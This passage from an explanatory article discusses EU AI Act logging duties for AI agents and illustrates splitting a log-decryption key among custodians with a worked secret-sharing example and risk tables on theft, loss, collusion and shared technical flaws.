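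Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where relevant, how its users can collect, store and interpret the logs. An employer can store ciphertext but can't interpret it without the key, which favours readable messages. A vendor could still answer that the Act requires a record of events, and that logging the time of the instruction and the resulting scores is enough. Regulators or courts may have to decide.

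Many agents will fall outside these duties. An agent that books flights or edits a game's code normally isn't high-risk, so Article 12 gives its principal no right to a readable log. Even for high-risk systems, six months may be too short. An applicant who learns of possible discrimination a year later may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the evidence.

### Dividing a key among custodians

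Someone has to hold the key to whatever records exist. If only the vendor holds it, the vendor can refuse access. If only the customer holds it, a thief may need to break into only one company. Another option is to split the key among three custodians so that recovering it takes any two of them.

One way is to hide the key in a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. A program picks a random slope, say 4, and calculates points on the line

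$$y = 7 + 4x.$$

It gives custodian A the line's value at $x=1$ (11), B the value at $x=2$ (15), and C the value at $x=3$ (19). Together, A and B can see that the line rises by 4 at each step, so its value at $x=0$ must be 7. A alone can't find the key, because a line through a single point can have any slope. Real systems use enormous numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as the three firms' fraud totals wrapped around at 1,000.

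A spare key divided between two custodians is hard to use when police demand quick access, but someone investigating an agent's mistake can usually wait a few days for both to act.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each year of obtaining any given custodian's share, by theft, bribery or pressure. With a single custodian, the key is exposed in 5% of years. If the three custodians' risks are independent, the chance that the attacker gets at least two shares is

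$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725,$$

or about 0.7%. The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two custodians can fail, and the second covers the failure of all three. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure.

Requiring more shares makes the key harder to steal but more likely to become unusable. The table also assumes that each custodian has a 5% chance of losing its share or refusing to use it.

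| Arrangement | Attacker can recover the key | Rightful users can't recover it |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 5% | 5% |
| Two custodians, both needed, as with Clipper | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three custodians, any two needed | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three custodians, all needed | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Clipper's agencies dealt with accidental loss by storing extra copies of their parts, but a copy doesn't help if an agency refuses to cooperate.

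The low risk for three custodians also depends on regularly replacing the shares. Otherwise, an attacker can steal one share this year and another six years later. Over ten years, each custodian has about a 40% chance of having its share stolen, so the chance that at least two do is about 35%. If the custodians switch to a new random line through the same key every year, shares from different years can't be combined to recover the key, and the ten-year risk falls to about 7%.

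Independence is harder to arrange. Suppose the three custodians are the vendor, an auditor and the customer, and the vendor pays the auditor. The auditor may store its share on the vendor's systems, or do what the vendor asks for fear of losing the contract. Let $r$ be the probability that the auditor simply shares the vendor's fate in a given year, and suppose that otherwise all three are independent. The annual risk becomes

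$$0.05r + 0.00725(1-r).$$

| How often the auditor shares the vendor's fate | Annual risk that an attacker recovers the key |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.7% |
| 10% of the time | 1.2% |
| Half the time | 2.9% |
| Always | 5% |

In the last row, dividing the key protects against theft no better than a single custodian would. The customer may also lose access, because if the vendor refuses to open the records in a dispute, the customer needs the auditor's share. An auditor who always sides with the vendor gives the vendor a veto, even though the vendor holds only one of the three shares.

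It would help if the customer or a regulator chose the auditor and the vendor couldn't dismiss it. But the custodians could still share a technical weakness. During the Salt Typhoon investigation, American agencies and their partners warned that the hackers often targeted features of Cisco's network equipment. If three honest custodians used the same equipment, one flaw could compromise them all. If such a flaw exposed all three shares in 1% of years, the total risk would rise from 0.7% to about 1.7%. Using custodians with different equipment and software can therefore reduce risk more than adding another custodian with the same systems.
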